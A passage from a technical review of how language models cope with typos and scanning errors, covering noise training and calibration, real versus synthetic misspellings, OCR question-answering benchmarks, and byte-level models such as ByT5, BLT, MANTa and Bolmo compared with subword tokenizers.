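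Ferianc and colleagues also found that calibration on clean images only weakly predicted calibration on corrupted ones. The average correlation between the methods' clean and corrupted rankings was 0.86 for error rate but only 0.50 for ECE. If the same is true of text, the improvement that Kim and colleagues found on clean text is weak evidence that calibration would also improve on text with typos. Ferianc and colleagues tested text classifiers too, but only on clean text.

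### What carries over to text

The blending step in AugMix has no obvious equivalent for typos. The average of two photographs is still an image, but there is no word halfway between "return" and "retrun". *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) makes a similar point about inputs made of discrete symbols. That paper's technique of including some unaltered examples in training to avoid miscalibration on clean data can also be used with typos. Half of the examples in Brom's training set are already left clean.

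AugMix also treats labels differently from ordinary noise training. Its loss applies the label only to the original image and adds a penalty when the model's predictions for two altered copies differ from its prediction for the original:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{original}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{original}},\, p_{\text{copy 1}},\, p_{\text{copy 2}})$$

The number *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. A developer could use the same loss with misspelled copies of a text. The penalty rewards the stability that Tao and colleagues measured, so it carries the same risk. If typos destroy the evidence for an answer, the model should become less confident, but the penalty pushes it to be as confident as on the clean text. Ordinary noise training instead assigns a high loss to confident wrong answers on corrupted copies, which pushes the model to lower its confidence.

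The improvement may also be smaller on text than on images. AugMix reduced calibration error on corrupted images while removing more than half of the wrong answers. Noise training on text has rarely raised accuracy by more than a few points at realistic typo rates, so higher accuracy alone can close only a small part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. To close the rest, the model would have to become less confident on damaged text. Under the mixture argument, noise training should teach it to do this, but a small gain in accuracy does not show that it has.

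Another difference is that Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks from random starting weights for 100 or 200 passes, while Kim and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes a model already trained on a large amount of text. Training on altered examples has less opportunity to change such a model, although there may also be less memorisation to prevent.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model on the same examples, with the same number of passes and the same learning rate. One copy would train only on clean text. For the other, a program would add new typos to half of the examples on each pass. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance. A third version, trained on random word edits, would show whether any effect is specific to typos.

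The test should cover clean text, the noise rates used in training and at least one higher rate. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), a study of how noise affects diffusion language models, is a useful template. It applies five kinds of character change at four rates and four other changes at three rates, giving 32 noisy conditions per benchmark. Testing on a kind of typo left out of training would show whether any improvement extends to unfamiliar errors. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise kept their test corruptions out of training.

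Each condition needs a large test set. With about 150 texts, Delaunay could only estimate that one change in ECE was between −2 and 9 points. The width of such an interval is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts, so narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 4,500 texts. A more accurate model would need fewer, because its results vary less.

The results should include average confidence minus accuracy as well as ECE, since ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) shows how much ECE alone can hide. It trained a typed decision model on data with some labels deliberately made wrong at random.

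| Wrong labels in training | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

With 10% of the labels wrong, ECE barely changed, although the model went from overconfident to underconfident. This matters for noise training because heavy typos can also leave a text with a label it no longer supports. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run. The researchers fitted their temperatures on data with wrong labels too, so they could not tell how much of the underconfidence came from training and how much from the temperature.

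The missing experiment should compare the models without temperature scaling, and then with temperatures fitted on the same clean examples. Fitting a temperature on noisy examples is a separate defence, so applying it only to the noise-trained model would make the comparison unfair.

Results for clean and noisy text must also stay separate. Suppose the clean-trained model is calibrated on clean text, but on noisy text it is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 90%. Noise training could halve this gap in three ways:

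- Accuracy on noisy text rises to 80% and confidence does not change.
- Confidence on noisy text falls to 80% and accuracy does not change.
- Confidence falls by 10 points on all text, which leaves the model underconfident on clean text.

Expected calibration error (ECE) on noisy text could be 10% in all three cases. Readers could distinguish them if accuracy and average confidence were reported at each noise rate, including zero.

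Researchers could get a first answer from Brom's matched models without any new training. They would still need to compare the probabilities the models gave on clean and noisy commands with whether each answer was correct.

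## Real typing errors and scanned text

A model trained on synthetic typos must handle text containing errors made by people and scanners. Several studies test how well synthetic errors substitute for these real ones. They measure accuracy or similar scores, not calibration, so any conclusions about confidence drawn from them are inferences.

### Collecting natural errors

Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles, so a program can compare versions and pick out small corrections. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues searched 320,000 pages for pairs of words that differ by one character, and collected 9,370 pairs for English and 3,300 for Hindi. Some of the pairs are not typing errors. In one of the paper's examples, the German "hören" (hear) becomes "hörten" (heard), which is also a valid word.

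Other lists of misspellings come from essays that teachers or researchers have corrected. Keystroke logs record every key a writer presses, including slips the writer fixes before anyone else sees the text. For scanned text, researchers pair the raw output of the scanning software with a corrected version of the same page.

A list of misspellings shows which errors people make, but not how often or where. To build a test set, researchers use a program to insert the listed errors into clean text at a rate they choose, which is the "hybrid" noise that Sperduti and Moreo describe. The lists also omit many words. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) replaced every word that had a listed misspelling, which changed only 25% to 54% of the words, depending on the language.

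### Losses from real misspellings

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters on clean text in six languages, then tested them on text with errors in roughly 8% to 15% of words. Average performance fell by 2.3 to 4.3 points, but these averages combine three very different tasks.

| Task | Source of the errors | Loss, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | Wikipedia corrections | 4.4 to 6.5 points |
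| Recognising what a user is asking for | Wikipedia corrections | 0.3 to 0.9 points |
| Finding names in a text | Keyboard typo program | 1.9 to 8.3 points |

The names task used synthetic typos because Wikipedia corrections rarely involve names. Without that task, the average losses range from 2.4 to 3.6 points. BLOOM-7B has the largest loss over all three tasks but is near the middle on the two tasks with real misspellings. The comparison between models is rough because the researchers did not test every model in every language.

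The noise rate explains only part of the damage. In the sentence-pair task, errors affected 14% of English words and 15% of Turkish ones, yet the model mBERT lost 10.6 points in English and 4.7 in Turkish. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues note that errors fell on verbs about twice as often in English as in the other languages they analysed, and a damaged verb can obscure a sentence's meaning.

They also fine-tuned BLOOM on corrupted text for the names task. Its score on noisy text rose by 0.5 to 2.7 points, and its score on clean text fell by about 2 points. In English, the gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the clean score fell.

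### A generator that imitates typing

Zhao and colleagues built MulTypo to make synthetic typos more like real ones. It bases errors on each language's keyboard and makes them more likely at some positions in a word than others. It never changes the first letter, because people rarely mistype the start of a word, and the last letter is twice as likely to change as the second. Insertions make up about 15% of its errors and the other three types of error about 28% each, because a study of keystroke logs found that insertions are less common.

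At least 15 people per language judged 30 sentences, half with MulTypo errors and half with random ones. In English, they found the typos natural in an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and 4.8 of the 15 random ones. MulTypo did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, all but Arabic. Readers can judge whether a typo looks plausible, but they can't tell whether a program makes it as often as people do.

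A test on one model, Gemma-3-4B, better indicates how similar the effects of the errors are. The scores are averages over four languages, and the rates are shares of words.

| Source of errors | Maths, 10% | Maths, 40% | Maths, 70% | Sentence pairs, 10% | Sentence pairs, 40% | Sentence pairs, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random typos | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 |
| Wikipedia corrections | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 |
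| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |

At a 10% rate, MulTypo and the Wikipedia errors do similar damage on these two tasks, while random typos do more damage in maths. That fits the diffusion-model test, where real misspellings hurt the ranking of answers less than swapped letters did. At 70%, however, MulTypo does far too little damage in maths. Zhao and colleagues write that its effect is generally between those of the other two sources, but scores were highest with MulTypo in 12 of their 15 comparisons. One likely reason is that MulTypo protects number words, while the Wikipedia list includes some replacements that change the meaning.

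The study also compared nine base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The tuned versions score higher on clean text, but with typos they often lost as many points as the base models, or more. With typos in 40% of words, the tuned Gemma models' scores on maths problems fell from about 48 to 33. A model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose, so this does not prove that the tuning itself causes fragility. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reduce the loss.

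### Errors from scanners

Scanning software repeats the same mistakes. *NAT* (2020) measured which characters one program confuses and found a bias towards similar shapes, such as "I" read as "1" and "$" read as "5". A generator that picks replacements at random rarely produces these pairs, and one that protects digits never produces the second.

The errors also cluster. Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2021), in *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling*, compared error rates sentence by sentence. In scanned text, many sentences have no errors and a few are barely readable, whereas simple generators give most sentences an error rate close to the average. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) finds that, within a text, real errors concentrate in short words with little context to help repair them.

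*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) tests how such errors affect question answering. The dataset has about 60,000 questions on historical documents, each with the raw scanned text and a corrected version. The raw English and French passages contain 6% and 13% more words than the corrected ones, which suggests that the software often splits words. The raw German passages contain 9% fewer, and examples such as "undvon" for "und von" show words running together.

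Six models with 7 billion to about 140 billion parameters answered from both versions. An answer counted as right if it contained the expected words.

| | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong characters, average | 9.9% | 5.2% | 28.2% |
| Wrong words, average | 25.9% | 19.0% | 87.1% |
| Right answers, corrected text | 53% to 60% | 48% to 58% | 11% to 18% |
| Right answers, raw text | 49% to 54% | 39% to 46% | 4% to 7% |
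| Loss, by model | 4.0 to 8.7 points | 9.4 to 11.8 points | 6.7 to 11.4 points |

The German results are weak evidence, because native speakers rated the correctness of the expected answers 1.6 out of 5 on average. The French losses are larger than the English ones, although the French text has about half the share of wrong characters. The expected answers are longer in French (3.1 words versus 2.1), so a scanning error is more likely to affect one.

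The researchers also sorted the passages into low, medium and high noise for each type of error. Answer quality fell as errors increased, and substitutions did the most harm in English and French. Substitutions are also the most common type of error in English, so passages with many of them probably contain the most errors overall.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from copying. A model can find the right place in the text but repeat a damaged name, such as "Bürgermeistet Mousson" for "Bürgermeister Mousson", and the test counts the answer as wrong. A score based on similarity of meaning fell by only 1% to 5% in English and French. If a model is confident in a copied name, the strict test will make it look overconfident. That is fair if the system fills a database, but harsh if it answers a reader's question.

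Correcting the text first does not reliably help. On 513 English questions, Gemma-2-27B got 46.2% right from the raw text, 43.1% after correcting the text itself, and 58.1% from the reference text. Exact matches improved with correction, though, from 9.4% to 12.3%. Scanning the pages again with better software would prevent many errors, but *Call for Participation* (Ehrmann, 2026), an invitation to a competition on correcting historical scans, notes that this is rarely feasible for millions of pages.

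### From synthetic training to natural errors

Early experiments on transfer between types of noise were discouraging. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (2017) found that noise training worked best when the training and test noise matched, but some of the benefit carried over to other types. According to Karpukhin and colleagues, Belinkov and Bisk found that training on synthetic noise gave no protection against natural errors, and that training on natural errors harmed translation of clean text.

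Karpukhin and colleagues got a better result with a wider mixture. They left 60% of words clean and applied deletions, insertions, substitutions and swaps to 10% each, with new errors on every pass. The table shows their German-to-English results on natural misspellings as BLEU scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Words misspelled in the test | Clean training | Noise training |
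|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Noise training recovered about half of the loss at the two higher rates and almost none of it at 2.4%. It recovered 28% at the highest rate in French and 21% at the highest rate in Czech. Deletions mattered most. Training without them lowered the score in the bottom row from 23.3 to 15.0, while removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3. Belinkov and Bisk had not used deletions or insertions, which may explain why their synthetic noise did not help.

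The same training brought no clear gain on Reddit posts, where slang, new names and emoticons are a bigger problem than typos. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) improved translation of posts from the same collection by using a program that imitates features of social media text.

A generator can also learn from the errors that text-recognition software makes. Namysl and colleagues turned 10 million clean sentences into images with 90 fonts, distorted the images and ran text-recognition software on them. They then trained a small model to turn clean text into text with similar errors. The table compares this generator with simpler ones at finding names in English news. The scores are F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of marked names that are right.

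| Training noise | Clean text | Same scanning software | Older scanning software | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| Random edits | 92.4 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| Confusions counted in scans | 92.6 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Learned generator | 92.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 90.9 |

Random edits account for most of the improvement. The learned generator adds 1.4 points when the test text comes from the same version of the software, but it brings no clear improvement on text from the older version or on misspellings from lists. None of the three kinds of training noise noticeably worsens results on clean text here.

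Training on noise that imitates one scanner's errors can help less on other scans than training on random noise. In *Cheap Character Noise for OCR-Robust Multilingual Embeddings*, Michail, Opitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that match sentences with their translations and tested them on Luxembourgish newspapers from 1840 to 1950. The original model found the right match 83.8% of the time. Training with random edits to 5% of characters raised this to 87.9%, while training with two kinds of simulated scanning errors gave 84.3% and 82.8%. The simulated errors worked better than random edits only when the test text also contained simulated scanning errors.

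The gain of about 4 points probably overstates the effect of the noise, because it is measured against a model that was not fine-tuned. The researchers also made a clean version of a second training set. Training on the noisy version gave a score of 84.9%, and training on the clean version gave 83.7%.

The training noise needed also depends on the kind of model. *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026) trained two models to correct scanned text. The subword model left 5.4% of characters wrong after training on random noise, while the byte-level model needed realistic confusions, such as "m" read as "rn", to reach a similar 5.65%.

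### Which mismatches matter for calibration

Training on synthetic noise can raise a model's accuracy and still teach it the wrong confidence. This can happen when the synthetic noise rate matches the real one only on average. Suppose 20% of the words in a scanned collection are damaged, but three quarters of the pages have errors in 4% of their words and the rest in 68%. A program that damages each word with a probability of 0.2 produces mostly pages near 20%. If the model gets 80% of answers right on those pages, it may learn to report a confidence of 0.80 whenever it sees damage. Suppose its accuracy on the real scans is 0.93 on the lightly damaged pages and 0.45 on the heavily damaged ones. Its overall accuracy is then 0.81, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident by 0.35 on the heavily damaged pages.

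Calibration is also harder to measure when errors cluster. The French questions in Piryani and colleagues' dataset come in groups of about six per passage, so one bad scan can cause several wrong answers. A confidence interval for ECE that treats the answers as independent will probably be too narrow. Computing the interval by drawing whole pages at random, instead of single answers, avoids this.

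The share of noisy inputs can differ just as much. Karpukhin and colleagues' mixture leaves fewer than 1% of ten-word sentences free of errors. This barely hurt translation of clean text, but a model that sees so few clean sentences in fine-tuning has little chance to learn how confident to be on them. Researchers often put errors into nearly every text in a test set too, and an ECE measured on such a set does not describe calibration in a service where most messages are clean.

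Errors that change the meaning are the hardest to deal with, because the text may show no sign of them. Suppose scanning software misreads the amount on 5% of invoices. A model that copies the scanned amount perfectly is right at most 95% of the time. If the training typos never changed digits, the model will still report near certainty, and it will be overconfident by about 0.05.

Scanning errors cluster, so damaged words on a page suggest that its digits may be wrong too. A model can learn this only from examples that contain both damaged words and damaged digits, with the amount printed on the paper as the label. Typo generators that leave digits unchanged never produce such examples.

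## Byte-level and character-level models

Noise training doesn't change the tokenizer, which still splits a misspelled word into different pieces from the correctly spelled one. A byte-level model reads bytes instead of pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a typo changes only the bytes the writer got wrong. This should make these models more accurate on noisy text. The experiments only partly support this, and they measure accuracy or similar scores, not calibration.

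### How one letter changes the pieces

The Turkish word "saatteki" means "in the hour", and "saatdeki" is a misspelling of it. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) lists how several tokenizers split the two forms. The last row adds their bytes.

| Tokenizer | Correct | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | sa, atte, ki | sa, at, deki |
| Gemma-2 | sa, atte, ki | saat, de, ki |
| GPT-4o | s, aat, te, ki | s, aat, de, ki |
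| TokenMonster | sa, at, tek, i | sa, a, td, ek, i |
| Bytes | s, a, a, t, t, e, k, i | s, a, a, t, d, e, k, i |

One wrong letter replaces two of Llama-3.2's three pieces but only one of the eight bytes. A subword model looks up a learned vector for each piece, so its input does not directly show that "atte" and "at" share letters. But re-segmentation does not always make the pieces worse. Gemma-2's tokenizer produces "saat", the Turkish word for hour, only from the misspelled form.

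Tao and colleagues measured re-segmentation by counting the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one, then dividing by the length of the clean sequence. They compared two kinds of noise, replacing 10% of characters and deleting 10% of words.

| Tokenizer | Words deleted | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
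| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The ratio falls towards 4 at higher noise rates, so its overall range is 4 to 10. It overstates the effect of a single typo, because changing 10% of characters takes many more edits than changing 10% of words. Replacing one character changes 2.7 to 3.7 pieces, while deleting one word changes 1.0 to 1.7.

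The harm depends on the kind of noise as well as the number of changed pieces. For the same number of changed pieces, deleting words shifts a model's internal representation of the text about three times as much as replacing characters. A model can often still recover a misspelled word, whereas deleting a word removes its meaning from the text.

### Reading one byte at a time

Computers store text as bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, the Turkish "ş" takes two and most Chinese characters take three. ByT5, a model from Google, reads and writes these bytes directly. Its vocabulary has 259 entries, while Llama 3's has about 128,000.

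The small vocabulary makes the model's input sequences much longer. A Llama 3 token covers 4.4 bytes on average, so a byte-level model processes about 4.4 times as many positions for the same text. Most language models are Transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers compare positions with one another, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. The longer sequence therefore requires about 4.4 times as much computation in the feed-forward layers and about 19 times as many comparisons in full attention. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) reports that feed-forward layers account for most of the computation in large models.

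Training on bytes is also much slower in practice. *MANTa* (Godey, Castagné and colleagues, 2022) timed small versions of T5, an older subword model from Google, on the same hardware. A training step took 1.13 seconds with subwords and 9.06 seconds with bytes.

CANINE, a character-level model from 2022, reduces computation by shortening the sequence. A small attention layer first mixes information between neighbouring characters, and the model then merges them at a fixed rate before its main layers. Merging at a fixed rate is simple, but it can divide the same word differently depending on where the word starts.

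### Grouping bytes into patches

Newer models choose the groups, or patches, according to the text. In Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues built at Meta, a small encoder turns the bytes of each patch into one vector, a large Transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder turns the results back into bytes. The large Transformer does most of the computation, and the amount it does depends on the number of patches.

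A separate small byte-level model decides where patches begin. At each position *i*, it estimates the probability *p*(*v*) of every possible next byte *v* and calculates the entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v \mid \text{earlier bytes})\,\log p(v \mid \text{earlier bytes})$$

High entropy means the next byte is hard to predict. BLT starts a new patch where the entropy exceeds a threshold or, in the largest version, rises sharply from one byte to the next. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy once the model has written "M". The large Transformer therefore works on choosing the composer, and the small decoder can finish the name.

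A typo can still change how text is split into patches, because unexpected letters are hard to predict and can create a new patch boundary. BLT also adds learned vectors for every run of three to eight bytes, and changing one byte in the middle of a text alters 33 of these runs. But the encoder still receives the individual bytes, so it can learn that two spellings are similar.

Other models learn where to place the block boundaries. Godey and colleagues' MANTa gives each byte a probability of starting a new block, and each byte contributes to nearby blocks in proportion to the probability that it belongs to them. Because these probabilities change smoothly, ordinary training can adjust them, and fine-tuning on misspelled text can adapt the segmentation as well as the rest of the model. MANTa's training step took 2.61 seconds, less than a third of the time for byte-level T5. H-Net (2025)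 also learns its boundaries, by comparing the representations of neighbouring bytes.

### Converting a subword model

Training a large byte-level model from scratch is expensive, and its developers have to keep up with constant improvements to subword models. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead converts a trained subword model, Olmo 3 7B, into a byte-level one. It keeps the main Transformer and replaces the parts that read and write tokens with a byte encoder, a boundary predictor and a byte decoder.

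In the first stage of training, the main Transformer stays frozen while the new parts learn to imitate the original model. The boundary predictor learns to cut text where the original tokenizer did, and its accuracy quickly exceeds 99%. It can look one byte ahead, which helps because "flower" could be a whole word or the start of "flowers". The encoder learns to produce vectors that have the same effect on the first four layers as the original token vectors. The decoder learns to give each patch the same probability as the original model gave the matching token.

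The first stage uses 9.8 billion tokens. In the second stage, the researchers train the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens, which they say is less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. That percentage excludes the first stage, which takes less compute per token.

Converted models can also reuse training done later on the original model. Minixhofer and colleagues took the changes that instruction training had made to the weights of Olmo 3's main layers and added them to Bolmo's. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo 3's 66.9%.

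Bolmo's boundaries may make it less robust to typos than a model that reads bytes throughout. The predictor learned to imitate a subword tokenizer, so it could split a misspelled word into the same unhelpful patches as the tokenizer would. The second stage and the access to single bytes may compensate. Bolmo's main benchmarks include tests of spelling and letter manipulation but no misspelled versions of ordinary tasks, so they do not show whether Bolmo is less robust to typos.

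### Faster patches or simpler bytes

Patches reduce the computation needed to process input, but a byte-level model still has to generate each byte in turn. Bolmo generates about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3. It becomes faster than Olmo 3 when its patches average about 6.6 bytes, though longer patches lower its accuracy somewhat.

*Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes three ways to speed up BLT. The first fills in a block of bytes together, as a diffusion model does. The second lets the small decoder draft bytes beyond the end of a patch, then checks them with a single pass of the full model. The third combines block-by-block generation with a check. The researchers estimate that all three can cut the data moved to and from memory by more than 50%, which matters because this traffic often limits generation speed. A classifier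 that outputs only a short label would gain little.

Other researchers have returned to "flat" models, which run every layer on every byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares flat byte-level and subword Transformers trained from scratch. It reports that the standard training recipe is poorly suited to bytes, because each byte carries less meaning than a token. Its byte models therefore add vectors for short runs of bytes, as BLT does, and use a wider window for combining neighbouring bytes.

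The argument for flat models is that patches can hide letters from most of the network. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained 24-layer flat and patch-based models and tested them on CUTE, a set of exercises such as inserting or swapping letters. The flat model scored 76.6%, and the patch-based design most like BLT and Bolmo scored 54.9%. A subword model scored 39.7% but generated text 3.6 times as fast as the flat model. In smaller models, keeping attention at the byte level mattered much more than keeping the feed-forward layers there. CUTE tests whether a model can edit letters on request, so a high score does not prove that the model can understand misspelled text.

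### When noise appears only at test time

Without noise training, byte-level and character-level models do not consistently handle typos better than subword models. Tao and colleagues found the clearest advantage. They trained CANINE and three subword models as embedding models, using the same clean data and method, and scored them on sentence similarity.

| Noise at test time | CANINE | BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT |
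|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters replaced | keeps 70% of clean score | keep 49% to 55% |
| 10% of words deleted | keeps 85% to 90% | keep 85% to 90% |

CANINE held up better than the subword models only with character noise, which suggests that its advantage comes from avoiding re-segmentation and not from general robustness. With that noise it still lost 30% of its clean score, while the subword models lost an average of 47% of theirs. Re-segmentation could therefore account for at most about a third of the subword models' loss, if nothing else about CANINE made it more robust. These relative losses do not show which model scored highest on noisy text.

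BLT shows a smaller advantage on errors that resemble typos. Pagnoni and colleagues tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. They compared it with a version of Llama 3 trained on the same data, and with Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 16 times as much data. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Change to the text | Llama 3, same data | BLT | Llama 3.1, 16 times the data |
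|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| All capitals, with spaces between letters | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Average of the five changes | 56.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 |

The paper lists BLT's average as 64.3, but the five BLT results average 65.1, which fits the 8-point advantage the paper reports. Most of that advantage comes from capitals, spaces and repeated letters. When 10% of characters were missing, BLT lost 22.4 points and Llama 3 lost 25.3, so reading bytes prevented only about 3 points of the loss. Llama 3.1, which was trained on more data, lost 23.4 points, so the extra data helped nearly as much.

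Godey and colleagues fine-tuned T5, ByT5 and MANTa on clean film reviews from SST-2, then randomly deleted, replaced or inserted bytes at 5%, 10% or 15% of positions in the test reviews. The three models performed similarly at each noise rate, so the byte-level models, ByT5 and MANTa, showed no clear advantage over T5.

The tasks may explain the difference between these experiments, since a review often contains several clues to its sentiment, while similarity ratings depend on the whole sentence.

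### When fine-tuning also includes noise

T5 fell behind MANTa and ByT5 when Godey and colleagues added the same noise to the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the noise increased, while MANTa adapted as well as ByT5 at all three noise rates. ByT5 adapted this well even though, given the same pretraining time, it had seen only about a fifth as many text sequences as MANTa.

This experiment suggests that byte-level models can benefit more from noise training than subword models, probably because what they learn from one typo carries over to others. A six-letter word has 150 possible misspellings with one wrong letter. A subword tokenizer may split many of them differently, and fine-tuning covers only a few of those splits. A byte-level model still receives five of the six letters unchanged in each misspelling. The kind of noise still matters, since the byte-level model for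 correcting scans needed realistic letter confusions in training.

The noise was heavy, at 15% of bytes, which puts an error in more than half of all five-letter words. The models were also small by current standards, with about 60 million parameters in T5 and MANTa. The experiment therefore does not show how much a large byte-level model would gain from noise training at the rate of ordinary typing errors. All the results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report each model's best accuracy on the development set.

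Results on text written by real users show the same trend but are less controlled. On a set of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, a larger MANTa model got 93.2% right. T5 got 91.5%, and Charformer, which also builds its own groups from bytes, got 92.7%. Each model had trained on comments from the same source. Godey and colleagues took the scores for the other two models from an earlier paper, so differences in pretraining may explain some of the gap. Slang and unusual names may matter as much as typos in these comments.

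### The effect of the tokenizer alone

Most comparisons of byte-level and subword models also vary the architecture or training data, but Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers, one of which uses ByT5's bytes. The models share an architecture, starting values and order of training documents, and each has about a billion parameters, not counting the token vectors.

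For the test, native speakers wrote altered versions of simple questions in five languages. The English noise category includes typos, scanning errors, wrong spacing and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets. The study reports the relative drop in accuracy, the same kind of measure Liu and colleagues used for code models. Multiplying each model's clean accuracy by one minus this drop gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on noisy text.

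| Tokenizer | Text read in training | Accuracy, clean English | Relative drop with noise | Estimated accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 100 GB | 90% | 14% | 77% |
| TokenMonster | 216 GB | 88% | 10% | 79% |
| Comma | 279 GB | 95% | 11% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2 | 452 GB | 100% | 15% | 85% |
| Aya | 468 GB | 97% | 19% | 79% |
| Average of all 14 | 372 GB | 95% | 15% | 81% |

On noisy English, the byte-level model had almost the same relative drop in accuracy as the average model, and it probably got fewer noisy questions right. Its drop was smaller than average in other categories. Spelling and grammar errors in English lowered its accuracy by 4%, compared with an average of 11%, and noise in the other four languages lowered it by 18%, compared with 21%. Each language has only 40 basic general-knowledge questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

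The byte-level model also read less than half as much text as any other model, because every model trained on 100 billion tokens and each byte counts as a token. When four models trained on the same amount of text instead, the pattern of robustness stayed the same, although the amount of text did affect accuracy on clean questions.

TokenMonster had the smallest relative drop overall, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes from English text. Its algorithm looks ahead before choosing where to cut and tends to represent a word the same way regardless of capitals or spaces. Altıntaş and colleagues think this consistency explains the result. If they are right, a better tokenizer could provide some of the benefit of byte-level input without the longer sequences.

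Tokenization cannot explain every error. When "week" was misspelled as "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, 6 of the 14 models answered incorrectly, even though both words are in the tokenizers' vocabularies. Larger models did not solve the problem either. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the average relative drop over all categories was 26% for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% for one with 7 billion.

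### Random segmentation

A developer can keep the subword tokenizer and make the model less dependent on one way of splitting each word. Many tokenizers start from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merge common adjacent pairs. BPE dropout randomly skips some of these merges during training, so "return" may appear whole in one pass and as "re" and "turn" or "ret" and "urn" in others. Subword regularization samples from several possible segmentations according to their probability. After training, the tokenizer uses its normal splits, so the model runs as fast as before.

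Unlike noise training, random segmentation changes none of the letters, so the original label is always right. But it never exposes the model to a misspelling, and some typos produce pieces that no segmentation of the correct word contains, as when "retrun" yields the piece "run", which it may do. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend further research on random segmentation as a way to combine the efficiency of subwords with some of the robustness of bytes.

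Random segmentation could also affect confidence, because it teaches the model to give the same answer with the same certainty however the tokenizer splits a word. This is right when only the split has changed. But after a real typo, an unusual split may be a useful sign that the text is damaged, and a model that has learned to ignore such splits might not lower its confidence enough.

### Accuracy on clean text

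On clean text, byte-based models score anywhere from slightly higher to several points lower than the closest subword models. The table shows both sets of scores in percent. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Byte-based model | Subword model | Test | Bytes | Subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level T5, base size | T5, base size | GLUE | 81.5 | 84.3 |
| MANTa, small | T5, small | GLUE | 77.1 | 76.6 |
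| BLT 8B | Llama 3 8B, same data | Seven tasks | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Flat byte model, 12 layers | Subword model, 12 layers | Three tasks | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Science questions | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Other multiple-choice questions | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | Code | 40.7 | 39.5 |

BLT's result depends on how it divides text into patches. The version in the table averages 4.5 bytes per patch on the training data, about the same as a Llama 3 token. The researchers lowered its threshold at test time, which improved accuracy but required more steps. Another version, which starts patches at spaces and averages 6.1 bytes per patch, needs less computation but scored 58.0%, two points below Llama 3.

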